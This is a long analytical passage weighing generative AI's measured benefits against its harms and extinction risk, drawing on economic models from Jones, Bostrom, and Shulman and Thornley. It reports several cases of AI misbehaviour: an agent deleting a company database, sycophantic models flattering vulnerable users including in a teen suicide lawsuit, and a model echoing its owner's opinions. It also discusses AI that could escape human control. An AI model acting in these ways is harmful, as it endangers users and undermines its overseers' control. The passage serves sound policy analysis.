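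Economy-wide figures don't yet show how large the benefit is. According to The Decoder, Erik Brynjolfsson estimates that American productivity grew by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly twice its ten-year average, and credits AI for some of the growth. But heavy spending on data centres could also have raised output, even if the AI running in them had helped nobody.

### From hours to an annual sum

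Suppose a biologist says AI saves her seven hours a week. Over 40 working weeks, that is 280 hours. If an hour of her time is worth $50, the benefit is $14,000 a year.

She may not have subtracted the time she spends checking the AI's work. Hall quotes Mihai Codreanu as saying that 46 per cent of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time on such checks. Subtracting a quarter leaves 210 hours, or $10,500. If she also overestimated the saving by a factor of two, the true figure is 105 hours, or $5,250.

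AI helps her write code and think of hypotheses, but it doesn't make her cells grow faster. If only a third of the remaining hours lead to anything she can test this year, the benefit falls to 35 hours, or $1,750, an eighth of the first figure. The wage, the factor of two and the final third are invented, and other values would give a different answer. For example, if she can spend all the freed hours in the laboratory, the last reduction doesn't apply. If AI lets her do an analysis she could never have done herself, that analysis may be worth more than all the hours saved.

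Bottlenecks can greatly limit the benefits of AI in software development. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent. The programmers started only 50 per cent more projects and released only 30 per cent more software, because people still had to do the later stages. Downloads and user reviews did not rise to match, which suggests that the extra software did little good.

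### The promised cures

The benefits that defenders of AI describe most enthusiastically haven't happened yet. In "Machines of Loving Grace", which Carlini quotes, Amodei foresees AI helping to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminate most cancer, and prevent Alzheimer's disease. He was writing about AI far more capable than the models of the time. A tally should therefore include these advances only as possible benefits of future models, with an estimate of their probability.

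Part of this promise became more believable in 2026, when AI proved mathematical results that people had failed to prove for decades, so it can produce important new knowledge. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) reports that 98 per cent of the scientists surveyed expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. But the study came from OpenAI, surveyed people who had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academics, and measured expectations rather than discoveries. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the participants' scientific messages to ChatGPT.

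Hall reports no acceleration in drug discovery or experimental biology comparable to that in mathematics. A computer can check a proof against formal rules, but a scientist who predicts what a protein does must make the protein and test it in a living system. About 44 per cent of the surveyed scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41 per cent reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. James Zou, who builds automated research systems at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories can mostly automate some chemistry, but that animal experiments are much harder to automate.

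This is better evidence that AI will produce promising ideas than that it will soon produce medicines. The backlog may well contain a cure for something, but somebody still has to find it. Drugs take years to test in patients, though, so the lack of a cure designed by a 2026 model is little evidence about whether there will be one in 2036.

Impressive figures for AI's contribution to science also need checking. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) carries an editor's note that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had disowned a student's study of AI in research. The university had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the results.

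### Harms that need no catastrophe

The $183 billion consumer surplus doesn't include harm to other people. When users say how much money they would want for giving up ChatGPT, they don't consider its effect on a neighbour's electricity bill. Carlini's list covers much of this harm. He concentrated on harms that arise because LLMs work, and left out those that come from selling AI products that don't work.

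#### Electricity

Electricity makes up less than 10 per cent of a data centre's costs, according to most of the reports Carlini had seen. The data centre's owner can therefore pay twice the usual price for power without much trouble, while households competing for the same supply can't. In November 2025 Carlini wrote that some consumers' bills had already more than doubled. Demand has grown since then. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computers in the largest operating data centre could draw 946 megawatts, enough to power nearly a million American homes by Carlini's rule of thumb. How much of the cost reaches households depends on local supply and on how regulators divide the bill for new power stations and lines. Lazer and colleagues report that 54 per cent of Americans would oppose a new AI data centre in their community and 22 per cent would support one.

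#### Accidents

In Carlini's example, a programmer connects a model to a company's main database without checking its work, and the model deletes the database. By 2026, accidents were also affecting people who had not chosen to use an agent, such as the Philadelphia police, who received a false murder tip. Most such accidents are easy to fix, but they are likely to become more common as people give agents more to do, and one rare, serious accident could easily do more harm than thousands of minor ones.

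#### Flattery of vulnerable users

Models tend to agree with the person using them, which researchers call sycophancy. In 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that would praise almost anything, then withdrew it after a weekend. The same tendency can be much more dangerous for someone in despair. The parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI after his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and discouraged him from leaving a sign that might have led his family to intervene. Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Futurism reported that it had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users.

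OpenAI said after the boy's death that its model responded safely in nearly all such conversations. Even if that is true, rare failures still matter because so many people use chatbots. If a billion people use them and one in a million comes to serious harm, 1,000 people are harmed. Milder harm is harder to establish. In a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22, which 404 Media reported in November 2026, a third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend were lonelier. That may be because lonely people are more likely to turn to AI for friendship.

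#### Surveillance

Following one person around a city used to take several people, so a government could follow only a few. LLMs can read the records of a whole population and summarize each person's life. Chatbots also collect new records, because people confide in them. TechSpot reported in November that 42 American attorneys general had objected to Character.AI selling its users' conversations in bankruptcy. The company has since said that user data will go to the buyer, except data from people under 18. Governments seldom disclose whom they are watching, so a shortage of figures doesn't show that the harm from surveillance is small.

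#### Cybercrime

Carlini expected criminals to use LLMs to search a victim's files for something embarrassing and write a personal blackmail letter, and noted that some malware had already begun doing this. The number of attacks is now the more visible problem. Nippon.com reported that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Investigators think many of the breaches involved AI, but nobody has shown that AI caused the whole increase.

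#### Lost jobs

Young workers seem to have lost the most so far. Payroll research by Brynjolfsson's team, summarised by the International Center for Law & Economics (2026), found that after ChatGPT appeared, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell about 16 per cent relative to its trend, while older workers were unaffected. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, reports a similar pattern inside firms. After firms adopt generative AI, their junior employment falls sharply compared with firms that don't, while their senior employment hardly changes.

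This is consistent with the German trial, because apprentices may do much better work with AI and their employer may still decide that it needs fewer of them. The trial gave everyone a task, so it couldn't measure AI's effect on hiring.

Wider job losses are less clear. Revelio Labs, which analyses workforce data, found in October that call-centre employment worldwide was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Yet the Philippine industry association told The Straits Times that its firms had added about 60,000 workers in 2025. In the McKinsey survey, 39 per cent of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce in the coming year. A similar share predicted this the year before, but only about half as many now report cuts. Those who keep their jobs may have to work harder. In workplaces where almost everyone uses AI, 66 per cent of the workers questioned by Lazer and colleagues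 said their employer now expected more of them.

#### Concentrated power

A company that controls what a popular model writes has some control over what millions of people read. In 2025, users who asked Elon Musk's model Grok about Israel and Palestine found that it searched for Musk's opinion and repeated it. Its developers called this unintended and said they had fixed it. Competing has since become extremely expensive. By late October 2026, according to Bloomberg, five American companies had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, mostly on data centres and equipment. Models that anyone can download are only some months behind the best ones. This limits the companies' control over what people read, but it also makes misuse much harder to stop.

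### Gains that belong to other kinds of AI

AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins and contributed to a Nobel Prize, is not a language model, though people who defend LLMs often mention it. Banning every chatbot would not affect it. Codreanu and colleagues counted more than 2,600 specialised models for jobs such as forecasting the weather or finding new materials. Scientists in their survey used specialised models about as much as coding assistants, so the seven hours a week are a benefit of AI in general, only part of which comes from LLMs.

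A good way to divide the credit is to ask what people would lose if only LLMs disappeared. Even a discovery made with AlphaFold may have depended partly on an LLM, for example if a biologist used one to write the code that analysed AlphaFold's predictions. Codreanu and colleagues found that LLMs and models like AlphaFold mostly do different jobs and work well together.

Chatbots can also compete with other uses of AI for resources. Carlini quotes Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which reports that employees using AI for drug discovery at the Chinese company Baidu had to suspend their research and give up their chips so that the company could develop a chatbot. In that case, the lost drug research should be subtracted from the benefits of chatbots rather than added to them.

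### Withdrawing, pausing and continuing

The case for building a stronger model should count only the benefits it would add to those of existing models. Another common error is to count the existing benefits as well. For example, a doctor who uses a current model to save an hour a day on her referral letters would keep saving that hour if nobody ever trained another model. Her hour is a reason to keep the current model available. If a stronger model would save her a second hour, only the second hour counts as a reason to build it.

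Suppose a stronger generation of models would raise American consumer surplus from $183 billion a year to $230 billion, an invented figure. The benefit to compare with the extra danger of building those models is the increase of $47 billion a year.

| Choice | What people lose | What harm remains |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw existing models and build no stronger ones | Present uses, worth perhaps $183 billion a year to American users; anything stronger models would have added | Misuse of copies that people have already downloaded |
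| Pause: keep existing models but build no stronger ones | Only what stronger models would have added, including any cures that depend on them | Everyday harms, and any catastrophic risk from existing models |
| Continue to build stronger models | Time to study existing models and prepare for stronger ones | Everyday harms, plus whatever danger the stronger models bring |

The benefits would keep growing during a pause in developing new models. The start-ups in the field experiment gained a great deal from finding new uses for existing AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that consumer surplus grew between March and July 2026 because more people were using the tools, although the value per user fell slightly. People could keep finding new uses, and the number of users could keep growing, for years without a new model.

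Still, stronger models clearly bring some added benefit. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the average value per user rose from $98 to $124.50, and the researchers think better models were part of the reason. The mathematical proofs of November also came from the newest models. Anyone who hopes for Amodei's cures may reasonably think that delay would lead to more deaths. But if laboratory work and clinical trials are what slow the cures down, a pause in training would delay them by less than the length of the pause.

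Taking the models away would be harder on people than never having had them. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants ChatGPT and training for data-science tasks outside their expertise. The consultants did better than a control group while they had the tool, but afterwards they were no better at answering technical questions without it. The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026) describes a three-month trial with 133 patent lawyers, in which junior lawyers gained the most from AI. After the researchers took it away, almost all the lasting improvement was among senior lawyers. So a withdrawal might hurt junior staff most, even though AI also seems to threaten their jobs most.

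The $183 billion is only a rough guide to the loss if AI were withdrawn from everyone, because the survey asked each person to give it up while everyone else kept it. A student might want $200 to give it up while her classmates still had help with their essays, but mind much less if the whole class lost it together. A hospital that had reorganised its work around the models could lose much more than its staff's survey answers about their own use would suggest.

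## Weighing benefits against extinction on one scale

Comparing hours saved and money gained with a small chance that everyone dies requires a common unit. Economists use money, and they put a value on the risk of death by measuring what people will pay to make their own deaths slightly less likely.

### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people each pay $1,000 for a device that cuts their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them will die this year. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life, the sum that people or governments will pay for risk reductions that together prevent one expected death, rather than a sum for which anyone has agreed to be killed.

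Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe two ways of finding the figure. Researchers can ask people what they would pay, or they can observe what people spend on smoke alarms and how much extra pay they demand for servicing nuclear reactors. American agencies rely mainly on wages, while European agencies tend to ask people directly. In 2021 the US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

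This is enough for a first comparison. At $10 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans come to $3,300 trillion. American users gain about $183 billion a year from generative AI, so the two sides balance when the extra chance of every American dying that year is:

$183 billion ÷ $3,300 trillion = about 0.000055, or one in 18,000

Current models fail this test by a factor of 18 if their risk is one in a thousand a year, but pass easily if it is one in ten million. Subtracting everyday harms from the benefits would make the test stricter. For a stronger generation of models that added only $47 billion a year, the invented figure used earlier, the limit would be about one in 70,000.

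The method gets worse as the risk grows. Someone who pays $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying can't pay at the same rate, $5 million, to avoid a 50% chance. A person's second million dollars is also worth less to them than their first. To weigh a risk of several per cent against incomes rising many times over, economists need a theory of how much good the extra income does.

### How long to run a dangerous machine

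The best-known model of this kind is in *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023). He imagines an AI that makes the economy grow very fast but could kill everyone in any year it runs. Society has to choose T, the number of years to run it.

Consumption per person starts at c0 and grows at rate g, so it reaches c = c0·e^(gT). The yearly risk of extinction is δ, so the chance that humanity survives the whole run is e^(−δT). Survivors then enjoy c for ever. How good a year of life is at that level of consumption is its utility, u(c), and being dead counts as zero. Society should choose the T that makes this as large as possible:

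e^(−δT) × u(c0·e^(gT))

Running the machine a little longer raises consumption by g·c a year. Each extra unit of consumption adds u′(c) of utility, so the gain is g·c·u′(c). The cost is a δ chance of losing u(c), which is everything. Society should stop when the two are equal:

δ·u(c) = g·c·u′(c)

Dividing both sides by c·u′(c) gives Jones's rule:

δ·v(c) = g, where v(c) = u(c) ÷ (c·u′(c))

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for Americans today. A life worth $10 million with 40 years left comes to $250,000 a year, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year. The rule doesn't depend on the size of the population, because everyone shares both the growth and the danger.

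If g is 10 per cent and δ is 1 per cent, δ·v starts at 6 per cent. That is less than g, so the machine is worth switching on. As people get richer, v rises, because another dollar matters less and staying alive matters more. They should stop running the machine when v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), every doubling of consumption does the same amount of good. If today's consumption is set at 1, then v = 6 + ln(c), and v reaches 10 when ln(c) = 4, so c is about 55. At 10 per cent growth that takes 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 per cent.

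With γ = 2, the value of extra consumption falls much faster. Utility is 7 − 1/c, so v = 7c − 1, which is 6 today and reaches 10 when c = 11/7, or 1.57. Consumption takes ln(1.57) ÷ 0.1 = 4.5 years to grow by 57 per cent, with a 4.4 per cent chance of extinction over that time. Jones reports the same results, rounding the chance of extinction to 4 per cent.

The gap arises because utility can never exceed 7 when γ = 2, and Americans already have 6. Unlimited wealth would make their lives only a sixth better. Running the machine for 40 years would give them a 67 per cent chance of a utility just under 7. Their expected utility would then be about 4.7, much less than the 6 they have with the machine off. With logarithmic utility, the same 40 years would give an expected utility of 6.7 (0.67 × 10), which is more than 6.

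If δ doubles to 2 per cent, δ·v is 12 per cent from the first day, so under either kind of utility nobody should switch the machine on. The answer changes when δ reaches 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7 per cent a year. Jones says he made up both the 1 and the 2 per cent figures.

He prefers values of γ above 1, as many economists do. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, cites evidence that the value of a statistical life rises by between 0.5 and 1 per cent when income rises by 1 per cent. This implies a lower γ, of roughly 0.3 to 0.8.

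With γ = 0.5 in Jones's model, v falls as people get richer, so δ·v never catches up with g, and the model implies that society should keep the machine running until extinction is almost certain. This alarming result is a better argument against extrapolating from the data than for running the machine, because the studies cover only the incomes people have now. Nobody has observed how people value their lives at 55 times the average American income.

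### Why longer lives change the answer

In a second version of the model, society faces a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone at once or raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking, first if AI affects only consumption and then if it also cuts the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. He repeats the calculation for an AI that makes consumption infinite overnight.

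| γ | Faster growth | Infinite consumption | Faster growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

For γ = 2, infinite wealth barely changes the limit on acceptable extinction risk, but longer lives multiply it by six. A second century of life is worth nearly as much as the first, whereas a second car is worth less than the first. Extinction also takes away years of life, so the added years can be weighed directly against those at risk. In the model's units, the future is worth 325 without AI, 342 with faster growth, and 458 with faster growth and longer lives. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − δ) × 458 is more than 325, which holds for any δ below 29 per cent.

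That calculation treats the longer lives as certain if humanity survives. If their probability were only one in five, the future with AI would be worth 0.2 × 458 + 0.8 × 342 = 365 on average, and the limit would drop to 11 per cent. It would drop further if ordinary medicine or existing models could deliver some of the same cures. The strongest argument for accepting a large risk therefore depends on the benefit with the least evidence.

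### Bostrom's patient

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) takes the argument from longer lives to its extreme. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, which he thinks is a better comparison than Russian roulette, the one critics often use. Without the operation the patient will die anyway, just as about 170,000 people already die every day from all causes.

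He considers only people who are alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately, with a chance x of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x below about 97 per cent

The limit is this high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year figure. If medicine stalled and people gained only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. A higher average lifespan is also not always a better deal. At a 97 per cent risk, people would trade 40 fairly secure years for a 3 per cent chance of 1,400, which most would surely refuse. Bostrom's later models therefore give each extra year less weight than the one before.

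He also allows for waiting. Suppose a launch today has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, and safety research cuts that risk by a tenth each year. Waiting one year is worth it, because the chance of surviving the launch rises from 50 to 55 per cent, a relative gain of one in ten, while about one person in 40 dies in the meantime. After roughly nine years, the risk is down to 20 per cent, and another year would raise the chance of survival only from 80 to 82 per cent. That is a relative gain of one in 40, which only just makes up for the deaths, so it is time to launch.

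Bostrom's tables mostly put the best delay at under ten years, unless the starting risk is very high and research is slow. Caring less about the distant future makes the best delay longer. For many settings, he favours moving quickly until the system is nearly ready, then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this kind of accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. A reader of the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, complained that the calculations assume away "almost all moral and practical problems" and would still support haste. The reply was that a narrow calculation can be one part of a wider view. Bostrom had said at the start of the paper that anyone choosing the best date overall would have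 to consider important factors he had left out.

He is right that delay leads to deaths, and people who call for a long pause should count them. But a launch differs from the surgery he compares it to, because the patient chooses for herself, her surgeon has operated before, and her family will survive if she dies. The argument also doesn't justify current models, which nobody expects to give their users another 1,360 years.

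### How much to spend on making AI safer

If companies are going to build dangerous AI anyway, governments still have to decide how much to spend on making it less dangerous. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, begins with a simple product. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth:

0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 a person

That is more than the about $85,000 that the average American produces in a year. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or roughly 6 per cent of GDP.

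Jones finds the result less odd when he compares it with Covid. By his figure, the disease killed about 0.3 per cent of the people it threatened. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP by staying at home and closing businesses, though he admits that nobody knows whether that was the right amount. Many experts put the risk from AI at least as high as Covid's. In an interview with Stanford GSB (2026), Jones said that even a 1 per cent risk justifies actions that are "economically large and meaningful".

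But $100,000 is what people would pay to remove the whole risk, and money may not be able to do that. In Jones's main case, AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. On these assumptions, and counting only people alive today, he finds that the United States should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, or more than $4 trillion a year.

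He then ran ten million simulations, varying the assumptions at random. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. In two-thirds of the runs it was at least 1 per cent, and in the other third it was almost always zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

These large percentages don't fit Jones's other figures. He values eliminating all the removable risk at 0.6 of a year's GDP. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half that risk, a benefit worth only 0.3 of a year's GDP. The first dollars spent do better, but even they return only about 42 cents each. The equations seem to count the benefits of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If the cost of all ten years is counted, the best amount to spend in the main case is zero. The simulations use the same equations, so their average is also too high. Jones marked this January 2025 draft as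 preliminary.

Despite the error, there is still a case for spending. If the risk is 5 per cent, the median answer in the survey of AI researchers, the first dollars return about two dollars each, even with such an ineffective way of reducing risk. At a 1 per cent risk, they would still return more than they cost if the first few billion dollars of research reduced the risk far more than Jones assumed, which is plausible in a field that has had little money. The case therefore depends most on how much the next billion dollars would reduce the risk.

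Lashkari makes a similar complaint. Jones offers a rough minimum, in which a 1 per cent increase in spending lowers the risk by 0.01 per cent of its current level. This would justify spending about 0.01 × $100,000 = $1,000 a person in total. Lashkari's slides put two question marks beside the 0.01.

Lashkari also doubts the comparison with Covid, which plainly killed people and which people knew how to avoid. Climate change may be a closer comparison, though its course is also easier to predict than AI's. Lashkari puts American spending on preventing it at roughly 0.6 to 1.2 per cent. Spending on AI safety is also hard to separate from decisions about how fast to develop AI, since most proposals for reducing the risk would affect development. The way researchers framed their survey questions may also have distorted the probabilities that Jones starts from.

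The deepest criticism is that counting only deaths leaves out catastrophes in which nobody dies. A permanent loss of human control would count as no harm at all if everyone lived to old age. Lashkari's examples of such catastrophes include mass unemployment and the concentration of political power.

### Prevention that pays for itself

Shulman and Thornley avoid Jones's assumptions about effectiveness by starting from a list of measures a government could fund. The list includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new germs, steps to make nuclear war less likely, and research on AI safety. They expect the package to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years.

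They want to prevent global catastrophes, by which they mean events that kill at least five billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put an American's chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster in the next decade at about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They then assume that the package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and work out what that is worth:

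1. A global catastrophe would kill at least five of the world's nine billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting the benefit by 7 per cent a year for ten years, because it arrives later than the cost, leaves $646 billion.

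The package passes the cost-benefit test, and about $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans alive today. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

The weak point is the 0.1, which is a guess. They defend it by asking readers to imagine thousands of worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. But the package could prevent fewer catastrophes than that and still cover its cost. At $400 billion, it would break even if it prevented a catastrophe in about one world in 1,600.

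Shulman and Thornley allot only a small part of the money, up to $10 billion, to AI safety and governance. Most of the package is for stopping pandemics, and they show that those measures would pay for themselves by preventing another Covid. The total is therefore little help in judging AI research, which has to be assessed separately. On the same cautious assumptions, $10 billion for AI safety would break even if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by one in 65,000. Someone who puts the risk from AI this decade at even 1 per cent need only believe that the research could remove 1/650 of that risk. This argument is much stronger than Jones's percentages because it depends on such a small reduction in risk.

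In October 2025, RAND published a report by Brian Jackson and David Frelinger on the same question. RAND's *September 11 2001 Terrorist Attacks* page summarises it as a way to consider what must be true for the benefits of measures against AI risks to justify their costs. Working backwards like this means people don't have to agree on a probability first.

For example, suppose a safety programme costs $2 billion a year. If it is meant to prevent an accident that would do $50 billion of damage, it has to lower the yearly chance of that accident by four percentage points to justify its cost. Engineers could usefully argue about whether it does. If it is meant to prevent the death of every American, it has to lower the yearly chance by only about one in 1.6 million. Nobody could distinguish an effect that small from no effect, so almost any proposal would pass a cost-benefit test if its supporters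 said it prevented extinction.

Measures that also prevent smaller disasters are easier to check. For example, a backup power system that can withstand a rogue agent is also useful in a storm. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, says that he and Frelinger described damaging AI incidents costing from millions of dollars to billions or more, by analogy with real cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters. He expects such accidents to become a normal part of life with AI, as they are with other complicated systems. Enough of them could wipe out the benefits of AI without any single catastrophe. He therefore argues that countries and companies should aim for the largest net benefit, and that a late adopter that handles accidents well could overtake the first adopter.

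### Extinction as more than eight billion deaths

Many people object to weighing benefits against extinction because extinction can't be undone. Jones's models already treat it as permanent, since everyone who dies loses all their future years, but they leave out survivors' ability to learn from a mistake and change course.

Suppose the yearly risk from a machine is either 0.5 or 3.5 per cent, and nobody knows which. The average is 2 per cent, so by Jones's rule nobody should switch it on. But if a year of testing could reveal the true figure, society could wait, then run the machine if the risk is the lower one. Switching it on to find out would risk extinction. Lashkari wants models in which information arrives over time, and Jones accepts that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further. Allowing for waiting and learning improves the calculation and favours caution.

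Lashkari also raises ambiguity aversion, which means judging each choice by the worst odds that seem plausible. Someone who did this would consider only the 3.5 per cent figure and refuse. The drawback is that any choice could then be rejected because of a frightening enough guess, even a poor one.

The objection that extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths is harder to answer. In Jones's model, a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, since each person's risk is the same. He notes that many people disagree, and that their view could lead to stricter limits. They have a good reason to disagree, because if 10 per cent die, the survivors can raise children, finish what the dead began and remember them. Economists measure the value of a statistical life from choices that protect one person at a time,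 such as buying a bicycle helmet, and those choices don't show what people would pay for humanity to continue.

### People who do not exist yet

Extinction would also prevent every future life, but standard cost-benefit analyses leave those lives out. Shulman and Thornley leave them out deliberately, because many voters don't think it a terrible loss if future generations never exist. A government that did think so would have to accept almost any sacrifice for a tiny reduction in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, and it would soon lose power. Shulman and Thornley argue that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would survive elections and reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy that counted future lives.

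This is a good reply when it comes to spending on prevention. That spending is already justified when only living people count, and counting their descendants too can only strengthen the case. Jones found that giving future people as much weight as a population the size of today's roughly tripled the value at stake.

The extinction risk worth accepting to launch a dangerous system depends heavily on whose welfare counts. If AI brings only wealth, caring about the distant future as much as the present pushes the acceptable risk towards zero, because the whole future is at stake. But if AI also halves the death rate, Jones finds that caring more about the future can push the acceptable risk above 90 per cent, because later generations would live longer too.

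That second result assumes that the choice is between now and never. If people could have the same longer lives a century later and more safely, an observer who cared equally about all generations would usually wait. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, from such a viewpoint, very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk. He reaches a different answer in his new paper largely because he counts a different group of people.

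### Consent and unequal gains

Cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses without accounting for whether the people who lose have agreed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports polling in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. An American company that launched a superintelligence before then, because it calculated that the expected benefits outweighed the expected harms, would be overruling most of its own country, and people elsewhere would have had no say in the decision.

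Economists often consider a project worthwhile if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers. This test works for a noisy airport but fails for extinction, because nobody can compensate the dead and no winners would be left to pay.

Jones's model also assumes that everyone shares equally in the growth. If only some people gain while everyone bears the 1 per cent yearly risk, the machine is worth starting only if the share who gain, multiplied by the 10 per cent growth, is more than the 6 per cent cost. More than six people in ten would therefore have to gain.

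Even people who would gain equally may accept different levels of risk. With γ = 2, somebody who consumes half the American average has a v of only 2.5. At a yearly risk of 2 per cent, that person's expected loss is 5 per cent, well below the 10 per cent gain, while the average American faces an expected loss of 12 per cent and should refuse. Jones concludes that poor people generally have more reason to gamble than rich people. Age also matters. If AI added 20 years to every life, a person with ten years left would accept a risk of up to 67 per cent to maximise life expectancy, but a child with 70 years left would accept only 22 per cent.

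*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. A selfish, elderly company head is therefore a poor judge of how much risk everyone else should take. Jones similarly points out that AI companies' decisions affect people who have no say in them. He expects the result to be inefficient without intervention, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

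Shulman and Thornley reply that cost-benefit analysis at least starts from what citizens would pay, so they seldom have to give up much more than they would choose to. This is persuasive when a government spends tax money on vaccines, but less so when a company exposes people to a danger, because people who would pay for safety have not thereby agreed to let the company take it away.

### When a small change reverses the answer

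A sceptic could fairly say that a method helps nobody if it recommends 40 years or none depending on whether an invented number is 1 or 2. Jones replies that he wanted to learn which assumptions matter, not to decide whether to shut AI down. Few people would have guessed that infinite wealth justifies so little risk and a longer life so much. Despite the criticisms, Lashkari praises the work and urges economists not to abandon important problems for lack of data.

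That defence is fair, but it limits how the results can be used. A minister can't use Jones's first model to approve a launch, since nobody knows whether the yearly risk is below the roughly 1.7 per cent at which the answer changes. The case for modest spending on prevention is much more robust. Raising the value of a life from $7 million to $11.8 million, or cutting the discount rate from 7 to 3 per cent, only makes Shulman and Thornley's package more worthwhile. If the package reduces the risk much less than they think, it isn't worth its cost, and a government that funds it has wasted $400 billion. But if Jones's machine is twice as dangerous as its owners think, launching it may kill everyone. Some people therefore prefer a fixed limit on risk to a calculation in which a large enough benefit can outweigh the risk of extinction.

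## Testing the comparison with cars and kitchen appliances

A fixed limit on risk could be based on the dangers people already live with. Cars kill more than a million people a year, but hardly anyone wants to ban them. A toaster can start a fire, but nobody expects it to seize control from humans. People use both comparisons in arguments about AI, usually to reassure.

*Binary humans, nuanced AI* (2024) points out that nobody can answer "Are cars safe?" without knowing the car, the driver, the roads and the other road users. "Is AI safe?" has the same problem. A useful comparison has to specify the AI and the ways in which it resembles the other machine. Five questions can test the likeness:

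1. Can society recover from the worst failure? A bank can refund a stolen payment, and a country can recover from a bad year on its roads.
2. Do failures happen independently? One driver's mistake doesn't make drivers in other cities crash, but a flaw in a popular program can affect every computer that runs it.
3. Do the people at risk choose it? A climber accepts the danger of a mountain, but someone who lives below a dam may have had no say in building it.
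4. Do engineers understand the mechanism? If they know why a brake works, they can predict when it will fail.
5. Can the thing pursue aims of its own? A system that looks for ways round obstacles may defeat precautions that would contain a passive one.

| | Cars | Toasters | Current LLMs | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly | Perhaps not |
| Independence | Mostly | Mostly, except for a faulty batch | Often not, because millions of people use the same few models | Probably not, if copies of one system run everywhere |
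| Choice | Partly | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Understanding | Yes | Yes | Only in part | Unknown |
| Aims of its own | No | No | Within a task, but none known to last from one task to the next | Possibly |

A comparison that fails one of these questions may still be useful for some purposes. For example, cars are a reasonable guide to how courts might treat a harmful chatbot, even though cars do not try to escape human control.

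### The bargain people make with cars

In a May 2023 tweet, Yann LeCun predicted that superhuman AI would bring a risk "worth the benefits, like driving, flying, or paying online". The argument is that people should be consistent. They keep driving even though they know cars kill, because cars are so useful, so they shouldn't reject AI merely because it might kill too.

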